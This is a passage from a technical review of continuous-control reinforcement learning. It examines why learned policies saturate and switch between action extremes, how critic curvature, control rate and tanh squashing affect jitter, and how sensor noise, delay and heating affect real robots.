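With three options per action component (full force either way, or none), it was competitive with D4PG and DMPO, two strong continuous-action algorithms, on tasks that included controlling a dog with 38 action components. With only the two extremes, it was also competitive with DrQ-v2 and Dreamer-v2 on tasks learned from images, although it lost some performance on the humanoid.

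A sum of separate terms cannot represent the need for two joints to act together. The researchers tested this with a game in which two players earn most when they choose the same direction and lose when they choose opposite ones. When the game lasted a single step and the penalty was high, the decoupled agent did not solve it reliably. When the choices accelerated a point mass over 1,000 steps, it succeeded, because each player could see which way the mass was already moving and push the same way. Here too the physics compensates for a crude controller, because the outcome depends on the accumulated motion rather than on any single command.

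Given these results, it is hard to dispute that extreme actions are sufficient for this family of benchmarks. The results cannot show that agents prefer extremes, because these agents had almost no other actions to choose from.

### Growing action grids

A coarse discretization of the actions helps an agent explore, but a finer one allows gentler control once the agent has learned the task. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) combined the two by starting with 2 choices per action component and increasing the number to 3, 5 and finally 9 during training. The increases either followed a fixed schedule or came when returns stopped improving.

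On Control Suite tasks with an added penalty on squared action, the growing agent finished with higher returns than an agent fixed at two action choices and explored better than one that had nine from the start. Discrete controllers also need not be jerky, since the growing agent's commands were at least as smooth as D4PG's on the tasks where the two were compared.

*Growing Q-Networks* also reports a case where the filtering explanation reaches its limit. On a simulated Sawyer robot arm that takes velocity commands, an agent that started with only the extreme commands did poorly until its action grid became finer. An agent that started with 9 options and grew to 65 performed about as well as D4PG on average.

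Alternating between the action limits causes more movement when the command sets velocity instead of force. If the velocity command for the mass in the earlier example alternates between +1 and −1 m/s every 20 milliseconds, the mass moves back and forth over 2 cm. This is 200 times the movement that the alternating force produced, because the mass no longer has to build up speed first. Position targets differ from both. For a simulated four-legged robot that takes target joint angles, *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* used 31 options per joint.

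In *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, published in October 2026, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker tried to place the finer options only where they would help. Their agent starts with both extremes and zero, then adds options next to those the critic rates highly and removes those with low ratings. They compared it with the two-valued MPO policy from 2021 on eight tasks, with seven training runs planned for each method. The table gives average returns.

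| Task | Selective growth | Two-valued MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Run | 713 | 738 |
| Walker Walk | 957 | 967 |
| Reacher Easy | 962 | 959 |
| Reacher Hard | 951 | 943 |
| Quadruped Walk | 924 | 812 |
| Cheetah Run | 788 | 648 |
| Fish Swim | 715 | 485 |
| Hopper Hop | 257 | 203 |

Two-valued control had the highest return of the tested methods on both Walker tasks. It clearly trailed on the last four tasks, but the table does not show that finer actions caused the gap, because the two methods also learn differently.

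The selective rule added neighbours to every option whose average rating was above 85% of the best, but the ratings of the nine options typically differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%, so every option qualified. When Nooranbakht and colleagues replaced the rule with uniform growth, 19 of 20 runs gave the same return. Starting with fewer options did matter. When all nine were available from the beginning, two of five Quadruped Walk runs ended at 761 and 582, against an average of 927 for the normal method.

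The nearly equal ratings are averages over many states, so the choice of action can still matter a great deal in each one. If full left is best in half of the states and full right in the other half, the two get the same average rating even though choosing correctly is essential in every state.

The fixed three-option decoupled network did very badly in the same comparison, with returns of 172 on Cheetah Run and 1 on Hopper Hop. These scores conflict with the competitive results of 2022, but they are poor evidence against coarse control. Nooranbakht and colleagues did not tune that baseline or investigate its failure, and they updated its critic only once every eight steps, compared with every step for their own agent.

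### Saturation rates in goal-reaching tasks

More recent studies have measured how often unrestricted policies reach their action limits. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) compares two algorithms that learn to reach goals. In contrastive reinforcement learning, the critic learns which states an action tends to lead to, and the policy chooses actions that make the goal likely. The new method, direction-conditioned policies, uses the same kind of critic and the same training settings but gives the policy a direction towards the goal instead of the goal's coordinates.

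After training, the researchers ran both policies without exploration noise and measured the share of action components with an absolute value above 0.95. If actions were spread evenly between −1 and 1, this share would be 5%. The table shows the measured shares and the percentage of trials that reached the goal within 1,000 steps. All figures are averages over three training runs. The "ant" is a four-legged robot, and the "pusher" is an arm that pushes a cylinder.

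| Task | Direction-conditioned: saturated | Direction-conditioned: reached goal | Contrastive: saturated | Contrastive: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 12.9% | 59.4% | 16.9% | 44.8% |
| Ant, big maze | 24.0% | 33.3% | 29.9% | 26.0% |
| Ant, hardest maze | 60.7% | 15.6% | 35.5% | 19.8% |
| Ant, movable box | 10.8% | 45.8% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| Ant, soccer | 33.3% | 11.5% | 36.3% | 24.0% |
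| Pusher, easy | 23.7% | 44.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| Pusher, hard | 23.3% | 52.1% | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Pusher, hard, far goals | 28.6% | 53.1% | 84.0% | 8.3% |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0.7% | 6.2% | 92.3% | 0.0% |

Seventeen of the 18 saturation rates are above 5%, and the median is about 24%. Saturation is therefore common in these tasks, but in most cases most commands stay away from the limits.

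The contrast is most striking in the humanoid maze, where the saturation rate was 0.7% for one algorithm and 92.3% for the other. However, neither policy had learned the task. The heavily saturated one never reached the goal, and the other reached it in about one trial in sixteen. The 92.3% rate is therefore not evidence that extreme actions are a good solution, and it may be a symptom of failed training. The pusher with far goals shows a similar pattern. Saturation is not a reliable sign of failure either, since the contrastive policy almost never succeeded on the easy pusher task yet had a fairly low saturation rate.

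Some of the averages also come from runs that differ widely. The contrastive policy's average saturation of 13.9% on the easy pusher has a standard deviation of 19.7 points, which is consistent with two runs with almost no saturation and one at around 42%.

### The same skeleton with muscles or motors

The muscle-driven walker of He and colleagues, with 89% of its commands near a limit, had a counterpart with the same skeleton but 14 motors instead of muscles. Only about 9.5% of the motor commands lay within 0.05 of a limit, compared with 5% if they had been spread evenly. Removing the simulated lag in muscle activation, part of the unusual muscle physics that might have explained the saturation, left it essentially unchanged. The muscle-driven policy also earned a high return, so the return did not reveal the saturation.

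He and colleagues then varied the entropy bonus, the part of the training objective that rewards the policy for behaving randomly. All the policies squashed their output with tanh. With the bonus computed before squashing, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% with no bonus and 19% with the bonus computed after squashing. The body, the task reward and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, so computing the bonus before rather than after squashing, a choice built into many software libraries, changed the saturation rate almost fourfold. These percentages include exploration noise and are not directly comparable with those from the goal-reaching tasks.

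### The claim that saturation is rare

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*. They derive a formula for how quickly the best action changes with the state, and the derivation holds only if the critic's estimate peaks strictly between the action limits. They justify this by saying that environments with tanh-bounded actions "rarely saturate the boundary", but they give no saturation rate.

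The remark is literally true, because tanh never quite reaches 1 or −1. But it doesn't make the formula valid, because the formula concerns the peak of the critic's estimate. If the estimate keeps rising all the way to the limit, it has no peak between the limits, even when the policy outputs only 0.97.

*Beyond Distributions* (2025) sampled actions from a SAC policy late in training and found that the slope of tanh was below 0.05 for 46.4% of them. These squashed actions lie beyond ±0.975, where 2.5% of evenly spread actions would fall. The samples include exploration noise, so the policy's mean action may saturate less often.

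Lee and colleagues could still be right about their own experiments, which used TD3 and SAC on six other tasks. The standard rewards for those tasks penalize effort, which should keep more actions away from the limits. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption does not hold everywhere. But saturation rates for a single task ranged from 0.7% to 92.3%, which leaves little basis for claiming that saturation is generally rare.

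### How far "by default" is justified

Extreme actions can fairly be called the default for simulated locomotion when the policy sets torques and the reward ignores effort. Theory predicts them in this setting, and the 2021 histograms show them. That description is too strong for continuous control in general. Penalizing effort can produce gentle balancing, coarse switching works less well when the policy commands velocities, and the choice of algorithm can matter as much as the task, so finding out whether a particular policy saturates requires measuring it.

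A saturation rate is also a poor measure of switching. Shamass modified SAC to make it easier for the policy to reach its limits, and some of the resulting policies stayed at one limit and never switched. By contrast, a learned flight controller in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) switched back and forth for part of a test while its output was not saturated.

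High scores in simulation don't measure wear. Benchmark rewards mostly measure how the body moves, and the body's inertia smooths out the switching. On a real robot, the motor and gearbox undergo every reversal at full strength, before this smoothing occurs. A command that reverses every 20 milliseconds does so 180,000 times an hour, even though the limb it drives may barely shake.

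## How learning adds switching that the reward does not call for

Some of these reversals do not raise the return. In the tracking task of Mysore and colleagues, an action a changes the gap s between the point and its goal to s − a. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the controller always takes a full step of 1 towards the goal. The point overshoots and the gap becomes −0.7. The next step brings the gap back to 0.3, and the cycle repeats forever. The linear rule a = s brings the gap to zero in one step and keeps it there.

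With negative distance as the reward, the all-or-nothing rule loses an average of 0.5 points per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −50.1, compared with 0 for the linear rule. Optimal control theory does not explain this switching, because the optimal behavior is to stop at the goal, and this agent can stop there exactly by choosing a = 0.3.

Less extreme rules can also cycle. One example is a = ks, cut off at ±1. Away from the limits, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k. If k is between 1 and 2, the point overshoots every time but the gap still shrinks. If k is above 2, the gap grows until the action limits stop it from growing further. With k = 3 and a starting gap of 0.1, the gap goes to −0.2, then 0.4, and then alternates between −0.6 and 0.4. Whether the point settles therefore depends on how steeply the action changes with the gap near the goal. The remaining question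 is why training produces such steep policies.

### Why an early oscillation can persist

Mysore and colleagues found that the same network came much closer to the straight line when they added a smoothness regulariser to its training loss. The network could therefore represent the better rule, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Their impression, which they did not test, is that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local optimum that the agents cannot leave.

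With an exact critic, the all-or-nothing rule would not be a local optimum. Suppose the agent chooses any action a now and follows the all-or-nothing rule afterwards. With negative distance as the reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the exact Q-function at a gap of 0.3 is

Q(0.3, a) = −49.75 − 0.50 · |0.3 − a|

for actions that leave a gap smaller than 1. It peaks at a = 0.3, so an agent that climbed it would stop overshooting. But the difference between the best action and a full step is only 0.35, or 0.7% of the total, and a critic that is wrong by one per cent can miss it. The oscillation also halves the benefit of accuracy. If the later actions tracked the goal perfectly, the coefficient would be 1 instead of 0.50. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the next step throws the point off target again however accurately this one lands.

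The choice of algorithm also affects jitter. Lee and colleagues trained TD3 and SAC without any smoothing on the same six tasks. TD3's smoothness score was between 2.7 and 4.2 times SAC's on four of them and about equal on the other two. On one of the four, a two-legged walker, the returns were nearly equal, at 4,834 for TD3 and 4,907 for SAC. Both algorithms had the same task reward, so the reward cannot account for the difference in jitter.

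Mysore and colleagues had seen a similar gap on Pendulum in 2020 and guessed that SAC's random actions let it explore better. SAC's entropy bonus could also explain the gap. An agent that acts randomly gains little from a narrow peak in the critic's estimate, because the noise often moves its actions off the peak.

### How the critic's shape sets the policy's sensitivity

Lee and colleagues trace the jitter to the critic. In TD3 and SAC, the actor learns by moving its action uphill on the critic's estimate. Suppose it has reached the top, so that in each state s it outputs the best action a*(s), and suppose this action lies strictly between the limits. The slope of the estimate with respect to the action is then zero:

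∂Q/∂a = 0 at a = a*(s)

This is true in every state, so the slope has to remain zero as the state changes. The state affects the slope directly, and also indirectly by moving the best action. Differentiating with respect to s gives

∂²Q/∂s∂a + (∂²Q/∂a²) · da*/ds = 0

and therefore

da*/ds = −(∂²Q/∂s∂a) / (∂²Q/∂a²)

The numerator measures how quickly the slope changes as the state changes. The denominator is the curvature of the estimate, or how sharply it falls on either side of the best action. When the peak is nearly flat, the best action is very sensitive to the state, because a slight change in slope moves the peak a long way.

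With several states and actions, both derivatives become matrices, and the curvature matrix has to be inverted. Let M be an upper limit on the norm of the mixed derivative, and suppose the estimate curves downwards by at least μ in every action direction. The inverse of the curvature matrix then stretches a vector by at most 1/μ, so the sensitivity in any state is at most M/μ. Adding up the changes along a straight line between two states gives the same limit for the policy's Lipschitz constant:

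L ≤ M/μ

A small error in the tracking task's critic shows what the ratio does. Suppose the critic has learned

Q = −k(s − a)² + 0.01 · a · sin(100s)

The first term is correct and peaks at a = s. The second is an error of at most 0.01 that oscillates as the gap changes. Setting the slope to zero gives a best action of s + (0.005/k) · sin(100s).

With k = 1, this policy has a slope of 1.5 at the goal. The point overshoots slightly, but the gap halves with each step. With k = 0.25, the slope is 3, and from a starting gap of 0.3 the point ends up alternating from one side of the goal to the other, 0.019 away each time. The error is the same in both cases. M falls from 3 to 1.5, but μ falls further, from 2 to 0.5, so M/μ doubles from 1.5 to 3.

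#### Where the proof fails

The formula requires a peak between the limits, so it does not cover bang-bang policies. The best action under such a policy has a derivative of zero except at each switch, where it is undefined.

The estimate also has to curve downwards in every action direction, but a neural network's estimate need not have this shape. A critic may have two peaks, for example one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. A small change in the state can then make the lower peak the higher one, so the best action jumps from one peak to the other even if each peak moves smoothly. Adding up small changes along a line no longer works when this happens.

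Even where the proof holds, M/μ is only an upper limit, so a critic with a high ratio allows a jittery policy but does not guarantee one.

### What the trained critics looked like

Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of trained TD3 critics on six tasks, over five training runs and ten episodes per run. In five of the tasks, the critic curved downwards in every action direction at only 14% to 47% of the visited points. In the sixth, a two-joint arm called Reacher, it did so at 100% of them. The researchers acknowledge that the bound therefore motivates their method but is not a general guarantee.

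The formula for da*/ds applies only where the policy's action is at a strict peak of the critic between the limits, and the critic almost always curves downwards at such a peak. The low percentages mean that at more than half of the visited points in those five tasks, the action was either at a limit or at a point where the critic's slope or curvature ruled out a peak, so the formula does not describe most of the behaviour it was meant to explain.

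The researchers also compared the uphill direction at consecutive time steps and counted a flip whenever it turned by more than 90 degrees. On Pendulum, which has one action component, the direction flipped on 25.4% of steps. The figure was 35.5% for Ant and 1.6% for Reacher. Learning from such a critic pushes the actor's actions in conflicting directions in neighbouring states.

The flip rate is weaker evidence than it looks because it ignores the size of the slope. Near a peak the slope is almost zero, so a tiny change can reverse its direction with little effect on the actor. Oscillation can also cause the flips, since an oscillating policy visits alternating states, where the uphill direction may well alternate too.

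The mixed derivative also grew during training. On LunarLander, where a craft must land using its thrusters, the derivative's largest value rose from 273 after 100,000 steps to 1,105 after 500,000. Lee and colleagues expected the derivative to grow as the critic fit a more complicated function. Some of the added detail may be correct, however, and the derivative does not distinguish it from error.

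### Smoothing the critic

To test the theory, Lee and colleagues added three terms to the critic's training loss and left the actor's update unchanged. They call the method Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization (PAVE).

The mixed-partial term adds small random noise to the state and penalises the squared change in the action slope. This penalty is approximately the noise variance times the squared size of the mixed derivative, so it reduces M without computing the full matrix. The consistency term compares the action slopes at a state and at the state that actually followed it, holding the action fixed.

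The curvature term keeps the critic from satisfying the other two terms by becoming flat. It penalizes the critic if the estimate does not curve downwards by at least a set amount along a random direction in action space, with every component +1 or −1. On average, this controls the sum of the curvatures, not each one. A critic with curvatures of −5 and +3 in two action components would pass with a sum of −2, although it curves upwards in one of them.

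The table compares plain TD3 with TD3 plus the three terms. The critic columns show the share of visited points where the critic curved downwards in every action direction, and the share of steps where its uphill direction flipped.

| Task | Smoothness score | Return | Critic curves downwards | Direction flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.809 → 0.541 | 228 → 265 | 35% → 84% | 18.4% → 3.3% |
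| Pendulum | 1.590 → 0.351 | −168.7 → −167.6 | 47% → 100% | 25.4% → 2.3% |
| Reacher | 0.053 → 0.039 | −3.55 → −4.02 | 100% → 99% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Ant | 2.039 → 1.768 | 4,299 → 4,649 | 17% → 66% | 35.5% → 33.3% |
| Hopper | 2.715 → 0.950 | 3,056 → 3,305 | 26% → 86% | 16.5% → 7.3% |
| Walker | 1.990 → 1.272 | 4,834 → 5,563 | 14% → 64% | 9.0% → 1.4% |

Jitter fell on every task, but average return fell only on Reacher. Much of the original switching was therefore not needed to earn the reward. Returns vary a good deal between runs, so the gain on Walker is more convincing than the gains on Ant and Hopper.

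The results with SAC were more mixed. PAVE lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.142 on LunarLander and from 0.548 to 0.290 on Pendulum, and both were the lowest scores of any tested method. On Ant, Hopper and Walker, the actor-side method of Kwak and Hwang gave smoother control, but its average return was lower on Hopper and Walker. On Reacher, PAVE barely changed SAC's score.

Noise in the observations reduced PAVE's benefit. On Walker with TD3, PAVE's score was 36% below plain TD3's at the lowest noise level and 22% below at the highest, which was ten times as strong. PAVE's return hardly changed between the two noise levels.

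Plain TD3 failed to learn another task, Humanoid, earning a return of 309. Its smoothness score was an excellent 0.06 (lower is smoother) because its output was almost constant. With PAVE, the return rose to 2,894 and the smoothness score to 0.76.

#### Which of the three terms matters

Lee and colleagues also trained TD3 on Walker with every combination of the three terms, on different hardware from the main experiments. Lower scores again mean smoother control.

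| Other terms in the critic's loss | Without curvature term | With curvature term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.828 | 1.650 |
| Mixed-partial | 1.754 | 1.718 |
| Consistency | 1.823 | 1.918 |
| Both | 2.095 | 1.483 |

They take the bottom row as support for the bound, since it suggests that reducing M with two terms makes jitter worse unless a third term protects μ. That reading fits the theory but conflicts with their main experiments on the same task, where the same two terms without the curvature term lowered the jitter score from 1.990 to 1.497. One combination cannot reliably both raise and lower jitter, so some of these differences probably come from variation between runs. The evidence for the full method is stronger than the evidence for what each part does.

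The curvature term still looks important on LunarLander, where adding it to the other two terms lowered the score from 1.177 to 0.541. Its weight has to be chosen carefully, because raising it a hundredfold on Walker made control smoother but cut the return from 5,383 to 4,253.

#### Cost

The extra terms slow training. Throughput fell from 35.6 to 25.0 steps per second on LunarLander and from 34.2 to 27.0 on Walker. Across the six tasks, the time to reach final performance ranged from 0.99 to 1.38 times that of plain TD3. The trained policy runs at the same speed as plain TD3's because the actor has not changed.

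A less visible drawback of PAVE is the tuning it needs. Lee and colleagues chose its three weights separately for each task, which led to three different settings for TD3. One of the baselines, the actor-side method of Mysore and colleagues, used the same settings on five of the six tasks. The comparison may therefore have favoured PAVE somewhat.

### Whether the critic is the cause

Lee and colleagues changed only the critic's loss, and the policy's jitter fell, so something about the critic's shape influences how much the policy switches. Generic smoothing of the critic worked less well. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each network layer can amplify its input, stopped the agent from learning. A penalty on the size of the action slope reduced jitter modestly on Walker and increased it on LunarLander.

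Lee and colleagues' own measurements make it hard to accept their stronger claim that the critic's irregular shape is the root cause. With the actor-side method of Mysore and colleagues, the score on LunarLander fell from 1.809 to 0.702, while the critic became slightly more irregular. Its largest mixed derivative rose from 990 to 1,218, and the share of points where it curved downwards fell from 35% to 28%. The return also rose, so making the actor less sensitive to the irregularities did not reduce reward. Reacher is a smaller counterexample, because jitter fell there while the mixed derivative rose from 16 to 26.

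A second difficulty is that PAVE may smooth away switches that the reward favours, along with errors. If the best policy is bang-bang, the slope of a perfect critic with respect to the action changes sign at every switch, and the consistency term penalises that change. Over a short control step with no effort penalty, a perfect critic is also nearly linear in the action, and the curvature term would force it to curve.

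The measurements cannot separate these possibilities because they cover the critic's shape, not its accuracy. A better test would compare the critic's ranking of actions with the returns those actions produce, before and after adding the terms. The higher returns on Walker and LunarLander suggest that error was a large part of the problem in those two tasks. In general, it is safer to say that an irregular critic is one source of jitter and that an actor can learn to be smooth despite it.

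### Why faster control makes the problem worse

A high control rate makes it harder for the critic to distinguish between actions. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second affects the future less than one that lasts a second, so the differences in value between actions are smaller. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved this in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, building on an informal argument by Leemon Baird from 1994.

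Let each control step last Δt, let r be the reward per second, and let the state change at the rate F(s, a). The value V(s) is the return from following the policy from state s. Taking action a for one step and then following the policy gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)Δt + γ^Δt · V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s, a)Δt

If V is smooth, V(s′) differs from V(s) by an amount proportional to Δt. Every part of Q that depends on the action therefore contains a factor of Δt, while V(s) itself does not shrink:

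Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(Δt)

In the limit of continuous time, Q is the same for every action and cannot help the agent to choose one.

For a single actuator whose switching function is w = 1, the Q-values of full force left and full force right differ by about 2Δt, which is 0.04 at 50 Hz and 0.004 at 500 Hz. A critic with an error of 0.01 can rank the two correctly at 50 Hz, but at 500 Hz the error exceeds the difference and can reverse the ranking.

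Tallec and colleagues found that DDPG and DQN, its discrete-action relative, collapse when the time step is small. They adjusted the discount factor to keep the horizon constant in seconds, so a shorter horizon alone does not explain the collapse.

One remedy is to learn V and the rescaled difference (Q − V)/Δt separately. This rescaled advantage still depends on the action as Δt shrinks to zero, and with this change performance remained similar over a wide range of time steps. Later work uses the same idea. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) trains with a continuous-time version of this advantage. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) treats the first action as a short control pulse and likewise rescales its effect, which would otherwise vanish in proportion to Δt.

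A critic that learns the whole distribution of returns, not only the average, has the same problem. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024), in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the return distributions of different actions also become indistinguishable at high control rates. In systems with random disturbances, the distance between two actions' distributions can shrink as slowly as the square root of Δt, while the difference between their averages shrinks in proportion to Δt. At ten times the control rate, the distributions are then about three times closer and the averages ten times closer. The agent usually chooses actions by their average return, where the difference shrinks faster.

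These results concern how well an agent learns. Linking them to jitter requires an inference, because Lee and colleagues did not vary the control rate. In the rippled critic above, k set the curvature of the correct part of the estimate. Quadrupling the control rate would reduce that curvature to about a quarter, as lowering k from 1 to 0.25 did. If the error stayed the same size, M/μ would rise, and a policy that used to settle could start to oscillate.

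Mysore and colleagues found that smoothing had the most room to help on Pendulum, LunarLander and their drone, where the policy acted much faster than the machine could respond. Control engineers normally want a sampling rate several times higher than the machine's fastest motion, because it helps them tell noise from real movement. For a learned policy, though, a higher rate also means that a tremor loses less reward, because the machine barely moves between reversals. This weakens the signal that would teach the agent to stop switching. Holding each action for several steps strengthens that signal but slows the agent's reactions.

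### Actors stuck near a limit

The critic's signal also has to pass through the function that keeps actions within their limits. With a = tanh(u), the actor adjusts u, and the chain rule gives

∂Q/∂u = (∂Q/∂a) · (1 − a²)

The factor 1 − a² is 1 in the middle of the range, 0.19 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99. An actor whose output is close to a limit therefore learns slowly, even if the critic correctly assigns a higher value to a gentler action. Under plain gradient descent with a constant critic slope, moving u back to 0 takes about 37 times as long from u = 3 as from u = 1, and about 2,000 times as long from u = 5.

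The flight controller in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* seems to have ended up in this position. During a simulated flight, it learned to make an aircraft's angle of attack follow a slow sine wave. One network turned the angle error into a desired pitch rate, and a second turned the pitch-rate error into a command for the control surface. Without a smoothness term, the inputs to the final tanh reached magnitudes of 7.5 to 10 in the first network and 5 to 7.5 in the second, where the slope of tanh is below 0.001.

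The resulting policy resembled the binary step from the tracking task, issuing full commands for any angle error above about 0.1°. It also tracked the sine wave badly, so the reward did not call for this behaviour. When the actor's loss included a penalty on command changes, the tanh inputs settled within 0.6 of zero and tracking improved.

They blame the lack of a smoothness term, and they blame large learning rates for pushing the network's weights into the flat region before the actor has learned much. Aggressive actions then make the aircraft oscillate, and the oscillation causes larger updates, which push the weights further out. They describe the process as irreversible because the gradient vanishes. The discount factor of 0.6 may also have contributed, since it makes the agent plan only about two and a half steps ahead. Saturation cannot fully explain the switching, because this controller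 also switched while unsaturated.

If the flat ends of tanh hinder learning, restoring the lost gradient might help. Shamass tried this in September 2026 on his moving-mass task, where the ideal solution is full force with one switch. He added a term to SAC's actor loss that passes the critic's slope to u without the factor 1 − a². The table shows averages over ten training runs of 40,000 steps. Episodes last at most 200 steps, so the worst possible return is −200.

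| Version of SAC | Return | Reached target | Steps with command above 0.9 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −31.6 | 100% | 32% |
| Extra gradient everywhere | −195.5 | 2% | 99% |
| Extra gradient only between 0.9 and 0.999 | −108.6 | 58% | 5% |

Plain SAC was already close to the optimum of −30.3. With the extra gradient applied everywhere, the policy went to a limit and stayed there, and nearly every episode ran out of time. Shamass explains that the added term keeps pushing towards the limit after the ordinary gradient has faded. Reaching full force is the easy part of this task, but the policy also has to reverse at the right moment, and the constant push towards the limit interferes with that.

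Restricting the extra gradient to commands near the limits also failed, but the resulting policy rarely used the limits. The restricted version gave no clear improvement in driving tests. Collisions fell in all four comparisons, but the car left the road more often in most of them. Most of those tests used a single pair of training runs, so the result on the moving mass is stronger evidence.

Shamass's experiment is compatible with the flight-control result. Plain SAC has an entropy bonus that pushes u away from the extremes, so its actor can reach a limit and still move back from it. The flight controller had no such bonus. The vanishing gradient plausibly explains why some actors remain stuck in a bad all-or-nothing rule, but it did not prevent SAC from using strong commands when the task required them.

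## What oscillating commands do to real machines

Selecting policies by their performance in simulation can favour ones that shake more. *Athena-WBC* reports that a humanoid controller followed its reference motions more closely without smoothness penalties, but its action rate, the average change between consecutive commands, rose from 0.54 to 1.46. On real hardware, sensor noise, delay and motors that respond differently from their simulated versions can all make the shaking worse, and parts also heat up, wear and vibrate.

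### Sensor noise

A real policy never receives the exact state s. It receives a reading o = s + ε, where ε is the sensor error. Ahn and colleagues use this to split the rate at which the action changes into two parts:

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J · ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖ · ‖dε/dt‖

J is the policy's Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each action component responds to each reading. Its norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the policy can amplify a small change in its readings. The chain rule gives da/dt = J · (ds/dt + dε/dt), and bounding the two terms separately gives the inequality.

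The first part comes from the robot's motion, so it depends only on the policy's sensitivity in the direction of that motion. Noise can push the readings in any direction, so the second part depends on the policy's greatest sensitivity. In a simulator with perfect sensors, the second part is zero, so a policy can be extremely sensitive in directions the robot's motion never takes without this showing up in training.

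Suppose a policy changes its command by 20 units per radian of joint angle, and the joint turns at 0.1 radians per second. The motion changes the command by 2 units per second. Suppose the angle sensor also has an error of 0.002 radians, about a tenth of a degree, and the error's sign alternates at every reading. If the policy runs at 50 Hz, the error in its input changes by 0.2 radians per second. This adds 4 units per second to the command's rate of change, twice as much as the motion. At 500 Hz, the same error adds 40 units per second.

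A policy close to a binary step is extremely steep where it switches, so even a tiny error near that point can flip the command from one limit to the other.

Noise can also reduce performance. When Ahn and colleagues added noise of up to half of each reading's usual standard deviation, the average return of plain SAC policies on the simulated one-legged Hopper fell from 2,656 to 1,114.

### Delay and motor lag

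Latency is the time between a sensor measurement and the resulting command taking effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators pause the physics while the policy computes its action, so the computation takes no simulated time. A real robot keeps moving during the computation, so by the time a command takes effect, it is based on an outdated measurement.

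The rule a = s normally closes the gap for the point on the line in one step, but it fails if every command takes effect one step late. A starting gap of 0.3 then produces the sequence 0.3, 0.3, 0, −0.3, −0.3, 0, which repeats. The point never settles because the controller keeps correcting an error that an earlier command is already removing.

For the general rule a = ks, the gap now follows

s(t+1) = s(t) − k · s(t−1)

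The oscillation dies out only if k is below 1. Without the delay, it would die out for any k below 2. With k = 1.5, the rule works in the undelayed simulator, but on the delayed machine the swings grow by about 22% per step until the command reaches its limits. The oscillation then continues indefinitely.

An agent that remembers its last command can avoid this by subtracting the command that has not yet taken effect. It chooses a(t) = s(t) − a(t−1), which brings the gap to zero in two steps. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) gives the general condition that if actions take effect k steps late, the state has to include the last k actions.

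Motors add their own lag because their output takes time to follow a new command. Consider a joint whose velocity command is −k times its position error, with k in units of 1/second. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the joint settles if k is below about 79 and oscillates at 12.5 Hz at that limit. If the motor also needs 20 milliseconds to complete 63% of any change, the limit drops to about 57 and the oscillation there slows to 6.8 Hz. A policy with k = 70 would therefore be stable in a simulator that includes the delay but omits the motor lag, and would oscillate on the real joint.

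Errors in the simulated motor can also raise the effective gain. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses the mismatch as the ratio of the real joint's response to the simulated one's. This ratio depends mainly on inertia for fast commands and on damping for slow ones. A real joint with half the simulated inertia responds about twice as strongly to a fast command, which affects stability in the same way as doubling the policy's sensitivity. Friction and external loads act as further disturbances.

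These effects can determine whether a policy works on hardware at all. In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), the learned policy for a four-rotor drone that lands on wheels transferred to the real drone only when training accounted for both motor dynamics and a 20-millisecond observation delay.

*Very High Frequency Interpolation for Direct Torque Control* (Kourdis, Stępień and colleagues, 2025) tests the role of delay more directly. The researchers trained a PPO policy to set the joint torques of Bolt, a small two-legged robot, so that one foot followed a moving target while the body stayed fixed. The network ran 200 times a second, and on the real robot the leg vibrated too strongly for normal use. The researchers then had the motor boards use the network's Jacobian to adjust the torque up to 40,000 times a second between network outputs. The vibration subsided, although the network and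 its sensitivity had not changed.

The same robot also vibrated violently under a classical controller running at 500 Hz when the gain was high. Kourdis and colleagues stopped raising the gain to avoid damaging the hardware. With the fast adjustments, they could safely raise it further, and tracking became more accurate. This kind of shaking is therefore not unique to learned policies, but a policy that has learned a steep response is a high-gain controller whose gain nobody chose. The result doesn't contradict the finding that high control rates make learning harder, because the network still ran at 200 Hz.

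### Heat, wear and vibration

Motor heating grows with the square of the torque, so an oscillating torque produces heat even if its average is zero. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this heating on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, at 0.494 watts per squared newton-metre. At that rate, a torque that alternates between +5 and −5 newton-metres in a hip motor produces about 12 watts of heat, as much as a steady 5 newton-metres.

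They also found that 10 extra watts in a motor eventually make it about 20 °C hotter, but only half a degree hotter after 20 seconds. The tremor in this example would therefore add about 25 °C during a long walk, but almost nothing during a training episode of a few seconds. Even if the simulator modelled temperature, the agent would have little reason to avoid the tremor.

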